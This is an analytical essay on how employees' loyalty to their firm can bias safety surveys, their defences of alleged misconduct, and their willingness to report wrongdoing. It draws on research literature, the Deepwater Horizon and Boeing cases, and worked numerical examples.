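Respondents' rank is one thing that can distort a survey's average. In 2003 Sara Singer and colleagues reported that front-line workers at 15 California hospitals gave more survey answers suggesting safety problems than senior managers did. Managers may identify more strongly with an organization they run, but they also spend less time where accidents happen and hear filtered accounts of them. If managers are overrepresented among respondents, the average rises. *Patient safety climate profiles across time*, a Swiss hospital study, notes that researchers almost always reduce individual ratings to averages, even though units, professions and levels of the hierarchy may see safety differently.

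An average for the whole firm can also hide a bad team. At the 36 factories, ratings of supervisors varied nearly as much between the teams of a typical plant (a standard deviation of 0.60) as between all 401 teams in the study (0.72). Top management's policies affected safe behavior through what happened in each team, so a worker with a reckless supervisor gets little protection from working at a plant with a good average.

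Survey averages can also mislead when many people don't respond. In the nuclear survey 48% of those invited responded, and in the manufacturer's survey 51% did. The error depends on how many people didn't respond and how much their views differ from those of the people who did. The average nuclear score was 5.6 out of 7. If the 52% who didn't respond would have rated their plants one point lower than those who did, the true average was about 5.1. At the factories, where only 12% didn't respond, the same difference would have lowered the average by 0.12. Nobody knows whether the nuclear workers who didn't respond were more critical; they may have been afraid to answer, or busy.

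Accident records, the obvious check on a survey, have a similar weakness. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or losing a bonus. If one plant has 30 injuries and records 10, while another has 20 and records 18, the more dangerous plant has the better record. Employees who want to protect their firm might both rate it highly and keep quiet about their injuries, in which case the survey and the record would agree but both be wrong.

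Employees leaving can raise a firm's safety score, just as it can lower the staff's average estimate of danger. Suppose 80 of a firm's 100 employees rate its safety at 4 and the other 20 rate it at 2.

| | Employees | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 80 rate 4, 20 rate 2 | 3.60 | 0.80 |
| After ten critics leave | 80 rate 4, 10 rate 2 | 3.78 | 0.63 |
| After all twenty leave | 80 rate 4 | 4.00 | 0 |

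When employees who are critical of a firm's safety leave, its average survey score rises and the remaining staff appear to agree more, even though the firm is no safer. A consultant might well describe this as a stronger safety culture. Replacing the critics with new employees does not necessarily correct the score, since newcomers have seen less and may have joined because they admire the firm. People who feel little attachment to an employer probably leave more readily, so these departures could raise both a firm's safety score and its average identification without either influencing the other.

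### The Deepwater Horizon and Boeing

In March 2010, consultants surveyed the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon*, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that BP had leased from Transocean. Transocean had commissioned the work, which covered its onshore staff and four rigs. On April 20 the well blew out, killing eleven people. According to the national commission that investigated the disaster, the consultants had judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management".

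In the same survey, the commission reported, 46% of crew members thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% thought there were not always enough people to do the work safely. The consultants also warned that front-line crews probably believed they knew all the hazards when they did not. A survey can't correct for that, because even candid employees can't report dangers they don't know about.

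Anyone who had seen the 46% would have had good reason to distrust the survey's reassuring answers, some of which might have come from the same frightened people. But the figure was not enough to predict the blowout, since crews on other rigs may have had similar fears and suffered no disaster. The accident record was also reassuring. On the day of the blowout, BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that made anyone miss a day's work. Such a record mostly reflects falls, cuts and crushed fingers, and is a poor measure of whether a crew can control a well.

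Senior managers and other employees can see the same company's safety culture differently, as an expert panel found at Boeing. The US Congress ordered the panel's review after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The panel took part in more than 250 interviews, examined surveys and company documents, and reported in February 2024. It also found that some employees doubted whether they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganized the unit of engineers who check aircraft on the regulator's behalf, which made it harder for managers to punish them, but the panel thought managers could still do so through pay and furlough rankings.

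Seven weeks before the report came out, a fuselage panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The expert panel did not investigate that accident, so the accident offers a separate check on its findings. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. That September the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed an engineer acting for the FAA to approve an aircraft that the engineer thought did not meet the standards, which is close to what the expert panel had feared. In October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production lines, the FAA let the company raise 737 production from 38 aircraft a month to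 42, but better production would not by itself mean that engineers had become less afraid to object.

### What to request with the average

An outsider can learn much more by asking the firm for the response rate, the spread of answers, the results by rank and team, the answers of people who have since left, and incident data. The survey results below are from two invented plants with the same score, each with 50 managers and 200 front-line workers.

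| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Managers who answered, and their average | 45, averaging 4.00 | 50, averaging 4.60 |
| Front-line staff who answered, and their average | 180, averaging 3.75 | 50, averaging 3.00 |
| Average given by last year's leavers | 3.70 | 2.20 |
| Leaks the plant reported | 12 | 3 |
| Leaks an inspector counted in its repair records | 13 | 11 |

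At plant B, 40% of staff answered the survey, against 90% at plant A, and half of plant B's answers came from managers, who make up a fifth of its staff. Weighting managers and front-line workers by their share of the staff lowers plant B's score to 3.32. This adjusted score still assumes that the 150 front-line workers who did not answer agree with the 50 who did, and the leavers' answers make this doubtful. Plant B also seems to have reported fewer leaks because it left most of its leaks unreported.

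The best way to see the spread of answers is to ask how many people chose each answer to each question, particularly those about reprisals and about what happens when work falls behind schedule. A firm may reasonably refuse to publish results for a team of four, since a supervisor could work out who had complained. It could still give those results to an outside evaluator who agrees not to pass them on, or combine the results of several small teams that do similar work.

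## Weighing an employee's defence of the firm's conduct

When a newspaper reports that a company cheated its customers or paid women less than men, reporters and regulators soon question its employees, and some of them defend the company. These employees are responding to a specific accusation, whereas employees who take a safety survey are describing their firm in general.

An employee's defence of the firm may be true, since accusations are sometimes false, and she may be the only person who can explain why. She may also be lying, or she may have convinced herself of something false. A promise of confidentiality does little if she believes what she is saying, so it helps to know how people convince themselves.

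### How people excuse wrongdoing

Few people who do wrong at work think of themselves as wrongdoers. The psychologist Albert Bandura explained this with the idea of moral disengagement. In his account, people normally reproach themselves when they break their own moral standards, but certain ways of reasoning prevent this, such as redescribing the act, passing responsibility to someone else, playing down the harm, or blaming the victim.

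Suppose a salesman at a pesticide manufacturer tells a farmer that a spray is harmless to bees, although he has read about a trial in which it killed them. He might tell himself that he was protecting his colleagues' jobs, that his manager wrote the sales pitch, that a few hives hardly matter, or that a sensible farmer would have asked for the data. He still believes cheating customers is wrong, but doesn't believe he has done it.

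Researchers measure moral disengagement by asking people how far they agree with excuses for misconduct. Ma (2019) asked 490 American employees about several such excuses in *The Effect of Leaders' Pro-Organizational Unethical Behavior on Followers*, a doctoral thesis at Michigan State University. One was "Customers who get mistreated have usually done something to bring it on." Employees who identified more strongly with their firm agreed slightly more with these excuses, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.20.

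Umphress and Bingham (2011), in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, described a closely related process, neutralization, in which people overlook the moral side of an unethical act. They proposed that identification, and a good relationship with the employer, can lead to misconduct in this way. If the salesman never claims the spray is harmless but leaves out the trial, he may think of this as a choice about what to put in a sales pitch, with no moral side to it. Milesi (2024), in *Exemplifying Procedural Justice While Strengthening Organizational Identification*, gives a phrase that people use for such cases, "omitting is not lying". He can sincerely tell an investigator that nobody lied to farmers, so it would be better to ask the salesman what he told them about the trial.

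Whole workplaces can come to accept wrongdoing as well. In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), Ashforth and Vikas Anand described how a corrupt practice becomes part of the routine, people share excuses for it, and newcomers learn both. At the pesticide firm, the sales team might leave the bee trial out of one presentation because sales are poor that quarter. The next quarter, somebody reuses the slides. Two years later, a new salesman learns the presentation without hearing about the trial.

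He can defend the spray sincerely, and ten colleagues who learned from the same slides will agree with him. An investigator who counts them as ten independent witnesses will be misled, since they all have the same source. Unlike them, the salesman who left out the trial at the start knows about it, and he might disclose it if asked directly.

### An awkward question at a family reunion

Ploeger and Bisel (2013), in *The Role of Identification in Giving Sense to Unethical Organizational Behavior*, tested whether employees who identify with a firm defend it more. They asked 318 full-time workers to imagine a family reunion where a cousin says he has read online that their employer may face a class action lawsuit over discrimination against women, and asks what they think. Participants wrote their answers as if the story were about their real employer.

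Each participant read one of two versions, assigned at random. In one, she knew only office gossip and unconfirmed reports. In the other, she had read the official reports and heard trusted female colleagues describe how they were held back, and the firm had just agreed to a settlement. Participants given this second version also read that it was "quite certain" that discrimination was occurring.

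The researchers gave a score of zero to any answer that readily admitted the firm's guilt. In defensive answers, they counted each separate defense, using five categories. The table's examples come from the study, and the last column suggests how useful each might be to an outsider.

| Kind of defense | Example | Value to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Praising the firm | "I have had a great experience with the organization" | Some, if the alleged conduct would have affected her |
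| Closing the subject | "I am not at liberty to comment" | None; she may be following a lawyer's instructions |
| Denying the accusation | "No, it is not our organization" | Potentially a lot, if she is in a position to know |
| Casting doubt on the accusation | "There are two sides to every story" | None, though it may be good advice |
| Minimizing the problem | "There is not a company out there that is perfect" | Perhaps a hint that the accusation is true |

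Two coders agreed well on how to count the defenses in an early sample of answers, and their agreement was lower but still acceptable across all the answers. Ten working adults who did not know the coding scheme also ranked three answers from least to most defensive in much the same order.

Participants offered an average of 1.4 defenses. Controlling for the version of the story, each extra point on the five-point scale of identification with their employer was associated with 0.3 more defenses. The relationship was weak, with identification accounting for about 2% of the variation (a standardized coefficient of about 0.14).

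The version of the story participants heard mattered more than how strongly they identified with the firm. Those who had heard only gossip offered 1.72 defenses on average, compared with 1.04 among those who knew that the firm was guilty. This difference of 0.68 is over three times the change associated with one standard deviation of identification, about 0.2. The next table uses the published regression to estimate the number of defenses for employees one standard deviation below and above average in identification.

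| | Weak identification | Strong identification |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt uncertain | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Guilt clear | 0.8 | 1.2 |

By these estimates, a detached employee who is unsure of the facts defends the firm more than a loyal employee who knows it did wrong. An outsider who hears many excuses may therefore learn more about how sure the employee is of the facts than about how loyal she is.

These estimates assume that identification has the same effect whether or not guilt is clear. Ploeger and Bisel concluded that clear guilt does not necessarily overcome loyalty, but they do not report comparing the effect of identification between the two groups, which a proper test would require.

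Some answers they counted as defensive were also reasonable. One they classed as casting doubt was "Don't believe everything you read until the facts come out", which is sound advice for someone who has heard only gossip. Part of the gap between the two versions probably reflects fair-minded caution rather than bias.

Bias may explain only part of the effect of identification. Participants had their real employers in mind, and people at fair firms may both identify more strongly and have better reason to doubt a rumor of discrimination.

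Employees who identified more strongly also reported stronger feelings as they answered, but identification accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Feelings were mild on average, at about 3 out of 7. Clear evidence of guilt reduced the number of defenses but made no detectable difference to feelings. An investigator who shows an employee the documents may therefore hear fewer excuses without making her feel any less defensive.

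Employees who had been with their firm longer also identified with it slightly more strongly (a correlation of 0.17) and offered slightly more defenses (0.16). Ploeger and Bisel point out that long-serving employees help to train newcomers, who could learn the defenses from them.

The study has several weaknesses. The researchers first invited their own contacts and asked each to forward the invitation to five others, so the participants do not represent employees in general. Participants filled in the identification questionnaire after writing their answers, and defending a firm could make someone feel closer to it. Both versions of the story also reminded participants that the firm's reputation was at stake and that their own might be. This may have led detached employees to react more like loyal ones, which would hide some of the effect of identification.

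The description of the "clear" version is also inconsistent. According to the method section, the firm was found guilty, but in the story that participants read, it settled. Firms sometimes settle claims they believe are false, so a few participants may have thought there was still something to defend.

The main result also seems to contain a misprint. Ploeger and Bisel give a *t* statistic of 2.35 for the difference between the two versions. (A *t* statistic compares a difference with the amount that chance alone might produce.) But their regression and their reported averages and standard deviations both imply a value of about 4.1. The larger figure also fits the level of statistical significance they give, so the result itself appears sound.

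Even a sound finding about how employees respond to a cousin at a party may not apply to an official inquiry. Employees risk little by brushing off a relative. An investigator can check what they say and may be able to punish lies, which could make employees more candid or more guarded.

### Whether loyal employees judge misconduct less harshly

An employee may publicly defend conduct that she privately condemns. Ma studied private judgment in an experiment that asked 300 undergraduates to imagine they had worked for a retail company for three years. Half read that the company was a good fit for them and that its successes felt like their own. The other half read that it was a poor fit and that praise for it did not matter much to them.

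Participants then read about their manager, Alex, who was competing with another company for a sales contract. In one version, Alex won the contract by exaggerating the product's merits and hiding its faults. In another, Alex lost the contract, took credit for the staff's work and left early while they finished it. In the third, Alex won through sales skill. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how immoral Alex's behavior was.

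| What Alex did | Rating with weak identification | Rating with strong identification |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived the client and won the contract | 4.11 | 3.67 |
| Took credit for the staff's work | 4.11 | 4.15 |
| Won the contract through skill | 1.87 | 1.77 |

Strong identification made participants more lenient only when the misconduct helped the company. An employee who identifies strongly with her firm may therefore complain freely about a boss who steals credit and still go easy on the same boss for cheating customers. Her willingness to criticize the firm on some matters does not show that she is impartial about others.

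Participants with strong identification were modestly more lenient but still thought the deception clearly wrong. They rated it 1.90 points worse than honest selling, while those with weak identification rated it 2.24 points worse, so strong identification was associated with a gap about 15% smaller.

It is also unclear which group was biased. Participants with weak identification had read that the company suited them badly and that they disagreed with their colleagues about its direction, so they may have judged the manager harshly because they disliked the firm. A third group with no particular feelings about the company would have helped to show which group was biased. The students' attachment also came from a paragraph about an imaginary employer, so the result may not apply to employees who identify deeply with a real firm.

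Ma also asked which excuse might explain the leniency. Participants with strong identification were more likely to agree that Alex's behavior served the greater good of the organization. They were not significantly more likely to say that taking advantage of the rival company was no big deal, or that it deserved to lose. But this analysis combined participants who had read about the deception with those who had read about honest selling. The second group could fairly say that Alex had served the company, because Alex had won it a contract. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about how loyal people excuse deception.

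Ma examined the same question in real workplaces by surveying 490 sales and service employees. They reported how often in the past month their manager had deceived or mistreated customers to benefit the firm, and how immoral they considered the manager's treatment of customers. For each extra point on the five-point frequency scale, the immorality rating rose by 0.67 points among employees with weak identification and by 0.50 points, about three quarters as much, among those with strong identification.

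Each employee was judging a different manager, though, and nobody else checked what the manager had done. "Often" might mean small exaggerations at one firm and serious fraud at another. If loyal employees' managers committed milder offenses, those employees would have been right to judge them less severely.

A loyal employee's standards may also depend on her department. *Egoistic norms, organizational identification, and the perceived ethicality of unethical pro-organizational behavior* (Graham, Resick and colleagues, 2020) reports three field studies of departmental "egoistic norms", which give employees little guidance about protecting the interests of outsiders. Employees in departments with these norms judged unethical acts on the firm's behalf to be more acceptable. Those who found such acts acceptable were more likely to commit them, according to their own reports in two studies and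 their supervisors' reports in the other. In the third study, egoistic norms had the strongest influence on employees who identified most with the organization.

This fits the idea that wrongdoing can become normal in a workplace. It also suggests that identification makes people more likely to accept whatever they are taught at work. A loyal employee in a department that takes customers' interests seriously could be strict in judging anyone who cheats customers.

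If loyal employees partly believe their own defences of the firm, the wording of a question matters. An employee who says her firm did nothing wrong is making two claims, one about what it did and another about what counts as wrong. She may be well placed to know what the firm did, but an outsider has no reason to adopt her standards. An investigator does better to ask her about specific facts, such as what a manager told a client, and then make their own judgment of how bad the conduct was.

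### Whether loyal employees break rules for the firm

Some employees go beyond excusing misconduct and commit it themselves. Researchers call unethical acts meant to benefit the employer "unethical pro-organizational behavior." Milesi gives the example of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Ma mentions a New York detective who, according to press reports, fabricated drug charges against innocent people to meet arrest quotas.

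The usual questionnaire asks people whether they would misrepresent the truth to make their organization look good, and whether they would withhold damaging information about it from customers. Someone willing to mislead a customer might well mislead a journalist or an inspector too.

Identification alone may not be enough to make an employee willing to act unethically for the firm. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) reports two field studies in which employees who identified strongly with their organization were more likely to act unethically for it if they also believed strongly in reciprocity, meaning that people should return favors. Umphress and colleagues suggest that such employees may expect the organization to reward them later. An employee who lies to defend the firm could therefore be acting partly out of self-interest.

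*Relaxing moral reasoning to win* (Chen, Chen and Sheldon, 2016) reports three studies in China and the United States on how identification leads to misconduct. In the first, employees who identified more with their organization committed more unethical acts for it, and moral disengagement accounted for the link. The second found the same pattern, which was stronger among employees who thought competition in their industry was intense. Competition may make excuses easier to find, since an employee can tell herself that rivals would do the same or that the firm won't survive otherwise.

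Surveys like these cannot show whether identification causes misconduct, because employees might instead cheat for a firm and then grow attached to it to justify what they did. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a third study, a vignette experiment that made participants feel either attached to a firm or detached from it (Ma's experiment used the same method). The results matched those of the surveys. Because the third study manipulated identification, it is better evidence that identification comes first. It doesn't establish that moral disengagement is the reason, because people who have already decided to cheat may look for excuses afterward. Participants were also imagining a job, and many people may be bolder in a story than at work.

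Managers whom employees admire can unintentionally add to the problem. In three studies with 690 participants in all, Milesi found that employees who saw their leader as the best example of what their group stands for tended to identify more with the organization, and were therefore more willing to act unethically for it. Apart from this effect through identification, such leadership did less to encourage unethical intentions where employees thought that their workgroup made decisions fairly. Admiring an honest boss may therefore give an employee both more reason to protect the firm and a better example of how to behave.

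Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023) pooled 31 samples, totalling 8,861 people, in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*. After correcting for measurement error, they found an average correlation of 0.19 between identifying with an organization and behaving unethically on its behalf. The true average plausibly lies between 0.13 and 0.25. The relationship was stronger among men, but neither age nor length of service made a significant difference to it.

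A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation, far too little to conclude that a particular loyal employee is lying.

Larger meta-analyses also support a link. One, of 67 samples and 20,957 people, lists identification among the factors associated with more unethical behavior on the firm's behalf. Another, of 54 studies and 14,836 people, found that the strength of the relationship depends on aspects of national culture, such as individualism. The two probably include many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the totals suggest.

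Employees who break rules for their employer may do so more out of self-interest than loyalty. Steele, Rees and Berry (2024), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, compared two explanations for this behaviour. The usual one is that employees mainly want to help an organization that they identify with and that treats them well. The other is that they mainly want to benefit themselves. The researchers drew eight predictions from each explanation and tested them against the pooled results of earlier research. The evidence supported two of the predictions about helping the organization and seven of those about self-interest.

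The average correlation with unethical behavior, ignoring its direction, was 0.09 for factors linked to helping the organization and 0.33 for factors linked to self-interest. These correspond to about 1% and 11% of the variation. Identification belongs to the weaker group, which explains misconduct as employees acting for a firm they identify with. But a group's average doesn't give the correlation for any one factor in it. The estimate of 0.19 from Dadaboyev and colleagues is about twice the average for helping the organization but well below the average for self-interest.

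Part of the gap may arise because much of this research relies on what people report about themselves. Someone who admits that she is selfish may also be frank enough to admit that she would lie for her employer, while a more guarded person denies both. Differences in frankness could therefore make the link between selfishness and misconduct look stronger. The desire to look good could weaken the apparent link between identification and misconduct, because an employee may claim to be both loyal and honest.

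Loyalty and self-interest are also hard to separate in practice. Someone who identifies with her firm may expect a promotion for protecting it, and a bonus or stock options give her a more obvious reason to do so. If the findings of Steele and colleagues hold up, an outsider who hears an employee defend her firm should ask what the employee stands to gain before asking how attached she is to it.

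### When nobody can deny the misconduct

When the evidence leaves an employee nothing to dispute, she might look for excuses, turn against the firm, or try to put things right. In Ploeger and Bisel's study, participants who read that the firm was guilty still offered about one defense on average.

Ploeger and Bisel discuss the possibility that employees respond to a scandal by separating themselves from the organization. Researchers call this disidentification. It goes further than indifference, because the employee defines herself partly by not being like the firm. She might say "they" where she used to say "we", and take some satisfaction in the firm's bad press. Her account may need checking as carefully as a loyal employee's, because she has a reason to make the firm look worse.

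Other employees feel guilty about misconduct they did not commit. In Ma's survey, employees who judged their manager's treatment of customers to be immoral tended to feel guilty about it. For each extra point of perceived immorality, guilt rose by 0.57 points among those who identified strongly with the manager and by 0.18 points among those who identified weakly. Attachment to the firm was associated with milder judgments of the misconduct, but employees who did judge it wrong felt worse about it if they were attached to their manager.

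Guilt can lead people to make amends. A month later, employees who had reported more guilt also reported treating customers more considerately than their earlier behavior predicted, and doing more volunteer work. Employees who had felt more ashamed treated customers less considerately than expected. Psychologists often describe guilt as a feeling about what someone has done and shame as a feeling about what kind of person she is. An investigator who makes employees feel that they are bad people for working at a firm may therefore get less help from them than one who focuses on the harm and how to repair it.

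These results warrant some caution because only 255 of the 490 employees completed the second survey. Employees who reported more misconduct by their managers were less likely to complete it, as were those who identified more with their firm, and these are the employees whose reactions matter most here. Helping customers is also much safer than reporting a manager, and the survey does not show whether guilt leads to whistleblowing.

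The *Deepwater Horizon* disaster put many BP employees in this position. No one could deny the blowout or the spill. For *Co-creating Relationship Repair* (2015), Jennifer Petriglieri studied BP executives during and after the spill. Executives who had identified with the company felt torn about it, troubled by both the accident and BP's handling of it. Some later recovered their attachment, particularly those who had been able to take part in the company's response, while others drew away from BP.

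After a disaster such as an oil well blowout, an outsider has to choose which executives to interview. An executive who worked on the response can describe it in detail. Her renewed faith in the company may be well founded if she saw it behave well, but it may also have returned because the work let her feel proud of the firm again. Her praise is better evidence about the response than about the decisions that led to the accident. To judge those decisions, an outsider would also want to interview executives who distanced themselves from the company, and compare both accounts with company records from before the blowout.

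## Interpreting silence, internal complaints and whistleblowing

Most employees never face an investigator's questions, so an outsider often has to judge a firm by whether anyone has complained. If nobody has, there may be nothing to complain about, or there may be a problem that employees haven't noticed or have kept quiet about.

Loyalty makes silence harder to interpret because it could lead employees either to stay quiet or to complain. Suppose the toxicologist at the pesticide manufacturer, who identifies with the firm, comes across the trial in which its spray killed bees. She might say nothing because a scandal would hurt a firm she thinks of as part of herself, or she might complain because she hates belonging to a firm that hides such results. A colleague who cares little about the firm has less reason to protect it, but also less reason to risk his job to improve it.

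### When loyal employees object

With his "normative conflict model", the psychologist Dominic Packer tried to explain when loyal members of a group go along with it and when they don't. Anvari (2018) describes the model in a doctoral thesis, *An Integrated and Empirically Tested Social Psychological Model of Whistleblowing*. In this model, a member who sees a gap between how the group behaves and some other standard can keep quiet, conform, leave, or dissent, which means criticizing the group's behavior to its other members. People who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms. But if they believe that a norm harms the group or betrays its values, they are more likely than other members to dissent, because they care what happens to the group.

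In this model, the toxicologist's response depends on how she thinks hiding the trial will affect the firm. She will object if she expects farmers to find out and stop buying, but her loyalty gives her a reason to stay silent if she thinks secrecy is keeping the firm in business. Loyal employees should therefore be quicker to object to theft and waste, which hurt the firm, than to profitable misconduct that hurts only outsiders. In Ma's experiment, too, strong identification made people more lenient only when the misconduct helped the company.

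Dissent stays within the group, whereas whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing to someone with the power to act on it, inside or outside the firm. Anvari, Wenzel and colleagues (2019), in *The social psychology of whistleblowing*, extended Packer's reasoning to whistleblowing. People belong to groups within groups, such as a team, a firm, a profession and a country. Someone who identifies with a wider group whose values her own group has violated should feel responsible for acting. She will probably talk to her colleagues if she thinks they will listen, and is more likely to report them if she thinks they won't but an outside body could force them to change.

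Descriptions of actual whistleblowers often suggest that they are loyal. Ethical Systems' *Why Do People Become Whistleblowers?* quotes the writer Margaret Heffernan describing them as people "whose identity is tied up with the organization". Michael Buhrmester's dissertation, *Understanding the cognitive and affective underpinnings of whistleblowing*, likewise treats whistleblowing as something people do for an organization to their own detriment. But stories about whistleblowers can't show how many equally devoted colleagues saw the same thing and said nothing.

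### Whether loyal employees complain more

Researchers call raising suggestions or concerns inside an organization "voice." *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice* pooled 40 studies and found that employees who identified more with their organization tended to speak up more. The strength of the link depended partly on common method variance, the misleading agreement that can arise when the same people answer both sets of questions in the same way. Because voice includes harmless suggestions, someone who proposes a better shift schedule may score as highly as someone who challenges a fraud.

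Studies of wrongdoing are more relevant, though most measure what people say they would do. In *Snitches get Stitches and End up in Ditches*, Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues reviewed 217 studies of intentions to report wrongdoing. In ten of them, people more committed to their organization were more willing to report, while in another, people with moderate commitment were the most willing. Two studies found that people were less willing if they thought a report might harm the organization. A committed employee might therefore be more willing than most to report a colleague for theft, but hesitate if the report could ruin the firm. These counts don't show how large the effects are.

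Anvari's experiments distinguish between objecting within a group and reporting the group. In one, 126 students imagined taking part in a study where the experimenter asked them to give false answers supporting the research team's hypothesis. Half read that the experimenter was a friend. The students then rated what they would do on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Experimenter is a friend | Experimenter is not a friend |
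|---|---|---|
| Object to the experimenter or team | 4.99 | 3.60 |
| Report them to an authority | 3.61 | 4.52 |

Students were more willing to confront a friend and less willing to report one. If employees behave similarly, a close team may argue a great deal about its own conduct but file few official reports.

Anvari found much less evidence that identification, as distinct from friendship, has these effects. He asked 229 academics to imagine that their university was paying half the salary of a star professor employed elsewhere so that it could count her publications in its research ranking. How strongly they identified with their university was almost unrelated to whether they would object inside it (a correlation of 0.04) or report it to an outside authority (−0.05). This is a weak test, because some participants saw nothing wrong with the scheme. But participants as a whole were much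 more willing to object inside the university (4.8 out of 7) than to report it (2.8).

In another of Anvari's studies, 49% of 228 people who had recently seen wrongdoing at work said they had reported it. How strongly they identified with the group responsible was unrelated to whether they had reported it (a correlation of 0.01). Those who identified more with their profession were somewhat more likely to have done so (0.24). This fits the idea that a strong professional identity makes employees more willing to criticize their firm. However, people who have reported a colleague may identify more with their profession afterward because they explain the report to themselves as a professional duty.

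Anvari also ran two experiments to test whether identification affects willingness to report misconduct. Listing good or bad things about scientific research changed how strongly people identified with science, but had no detectable effect on their willingness to report scientific misconduct in either experiment. The exercise may have been too weak, or identifying strongly with a wider group may not make people more willing to report.

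### Friends, bosses and other teams

An employee's relationship with the wrongdoer may matter more than her relationship with the firm. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people and were surprised to find that people closer to a wrongdoer were more willing to report him.

Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022), in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, suggested that "closeness" had been used to mean two different things, emotional closeness and closeness in rank. They pooled 22 experiments and examined the two separately. People were 0.46 standard deviations less willing to report someone they felt close to. A typical person asked about a friend was about as willing as someone at the 32nd percentile of those asked about a more distant colleague. But people were 0.34 standard deviations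 more willing to report a peer than a superior.

These experiments measured only intentions. One of them was Anvari's study of friendship, so the two sources are not fully independent. Batolas and colleagues also left out studies of people's ties to the organization. Still, their result on rank suggests that silence about senior managers, whose decisions usually concern outsiders most, deserves less weight than silence about junior staff.

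The best evidence on what people actually do comes from a 2010 survey of US federal employees. About 9% of respondents said they had seen, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. In *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, Bergemann and Aven (2023) analyzed 2,901 of these witnesses. Of this group, 54% had reported the activity to someone able to act, such as a supervisor or an inspector. Bergemann and Aven then compared witnesses by how strongly they agreed that their work unit had a spirit of cooperation and teamwork.

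| Who was responsible | Reported it, least cooperative units | Reported it, most cooperative units |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the witness's own workgroup | 61% | 48% |
| Someone outside the workgroup | 42% | 59% |

Bergemann and Aven's explanation is that members of a close group protect one another. They are reluctant to report a teammate, but they are more willing to report someone outside the group because they expect their teammates to back them up if anyone retaliates. Someone from outside who wants to know about a close-knit sales team should therefore talk to the accountants who process its orders as well as to the team.

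The survey asked about teamwork after the witnesses had decided whether to report. Reporting a teammate could easily spoil the atmosphere and so produce some of the same pattern. But the pattern remained when Bergemann and Aven dropped people who had met with hostility or received credit from management after reporting, and when, in a separate analysis, they kept only reporters who had stayed anonymous. It also appeared in an experiment in which 294 working adults imagined belonging to a close or a divided team, although that experiment again measured intentions.

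Getting along with one's team is different from identifying with one's employer, so the survey doesn't directly test whether loyalty to a firm keeps employees silent. Most of its categories of wrongdoing, such as stolen property and badly managed programs, also harmed the employer. Employees might well report misconduct less often when it benefits the company at the public's expense.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that characteristics of the person, the situation and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they did. Effects found in studies of intentions may therefore be smaller in real cases, where someone can lose her job for reporting.

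### Whether employees know more than they report

In Bergemann and Aven's data, 54% of witnesses reported what they saw and 46% did not. The 46% may understate silence, because they left out witnesses who had told only coworkers or an unspecified person. Counting those people as silent lowers the share who reported to about 47%. Batolas and colleagues cite a lower figure for silence from a 2018 business survey, in which nearly 30% of employees who observed misconduct did not report it. All these figures leave out anyone who saw misconduct but didn't recognize it, such as the salesman who learned the pesticide presentation without hearing about the bees.

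Employees may also reveal something about misconduct without reporting it. *Tone at the Bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2021) examines anonymous reviews of employers on Glassdoor. According to a summary by the consultancy Wadds, *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, the study collected reviews of more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016 and used an algorithm to find which words tended to precede violations that later came to light. The resulting measure distinguished high-risk firms from low-risk ones. Wadds adds that the measure tracked misconduct between 2009 and 2013 at Wells Fargo, which was caught in 2016 opening two million fake accounts.

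Campbell and Shang argue in *Tone at the Bottom* that inside information about misconduct is likely to be widespread among employees. Their results are consistent with this, but don't prove it. The words their algorithm linked to misconduct included "favoritism", "harass", "hostile" and "bureaucracy", according to a newspaper report quoted by Good Jobs First, a watchdog group whose database of corporate violations the study used. Someone who complains about a hostile manager may know nothing about fake accounts. The algorithm may have identified unpleasant workplaces, where misconduct is also more common.

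*Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, a summary of research published by Columbia Law School on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, provides better evidence of inside knowledge. Employees' overall ratings of their firms fell by 0.20 standard deviations while financial misconduct was under way but not yet public. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the firm's headquarters state, and those more likely to be managers. These groups were the most likely to have known about the misconduct. But they would also be the first to suffer if the firm was in financial trouble, and that trouble could have caused both the misconduct and their unhappiness.

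A drop of this size is hard to detect at a single firm. If the drop is measured against the spread of individual ratings, the average rating at a firm with 100 reviews a year would typically move by about 0.14 standard deviations from one year to the next by chance alone. Reviews can help a regulator decide which of a thousand firms to inspect first, but they can't show that a particular firm has done anything wrong.

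### How much silence is worth

How much an outsider can infer from silence depends on how likely staff would be to expose misconduct if it existed. Suppose that 20 of 100 similar firms are engaged in serious misconduct and that nobody makes a false report. If staff would expose real misconduct 30% of the time, they expose 6 of the 20 firms. Of the 94 firms where staff stay silent, 14 are engaged in misconduct, so silence lowers the estimated chance of misconduct from 20% to about 15%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

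| Chance that staff would expose real misconduct | Chance of misconduct if nobody has |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 15% | 17.5% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 54% | 10% |
| 90% | 2% |

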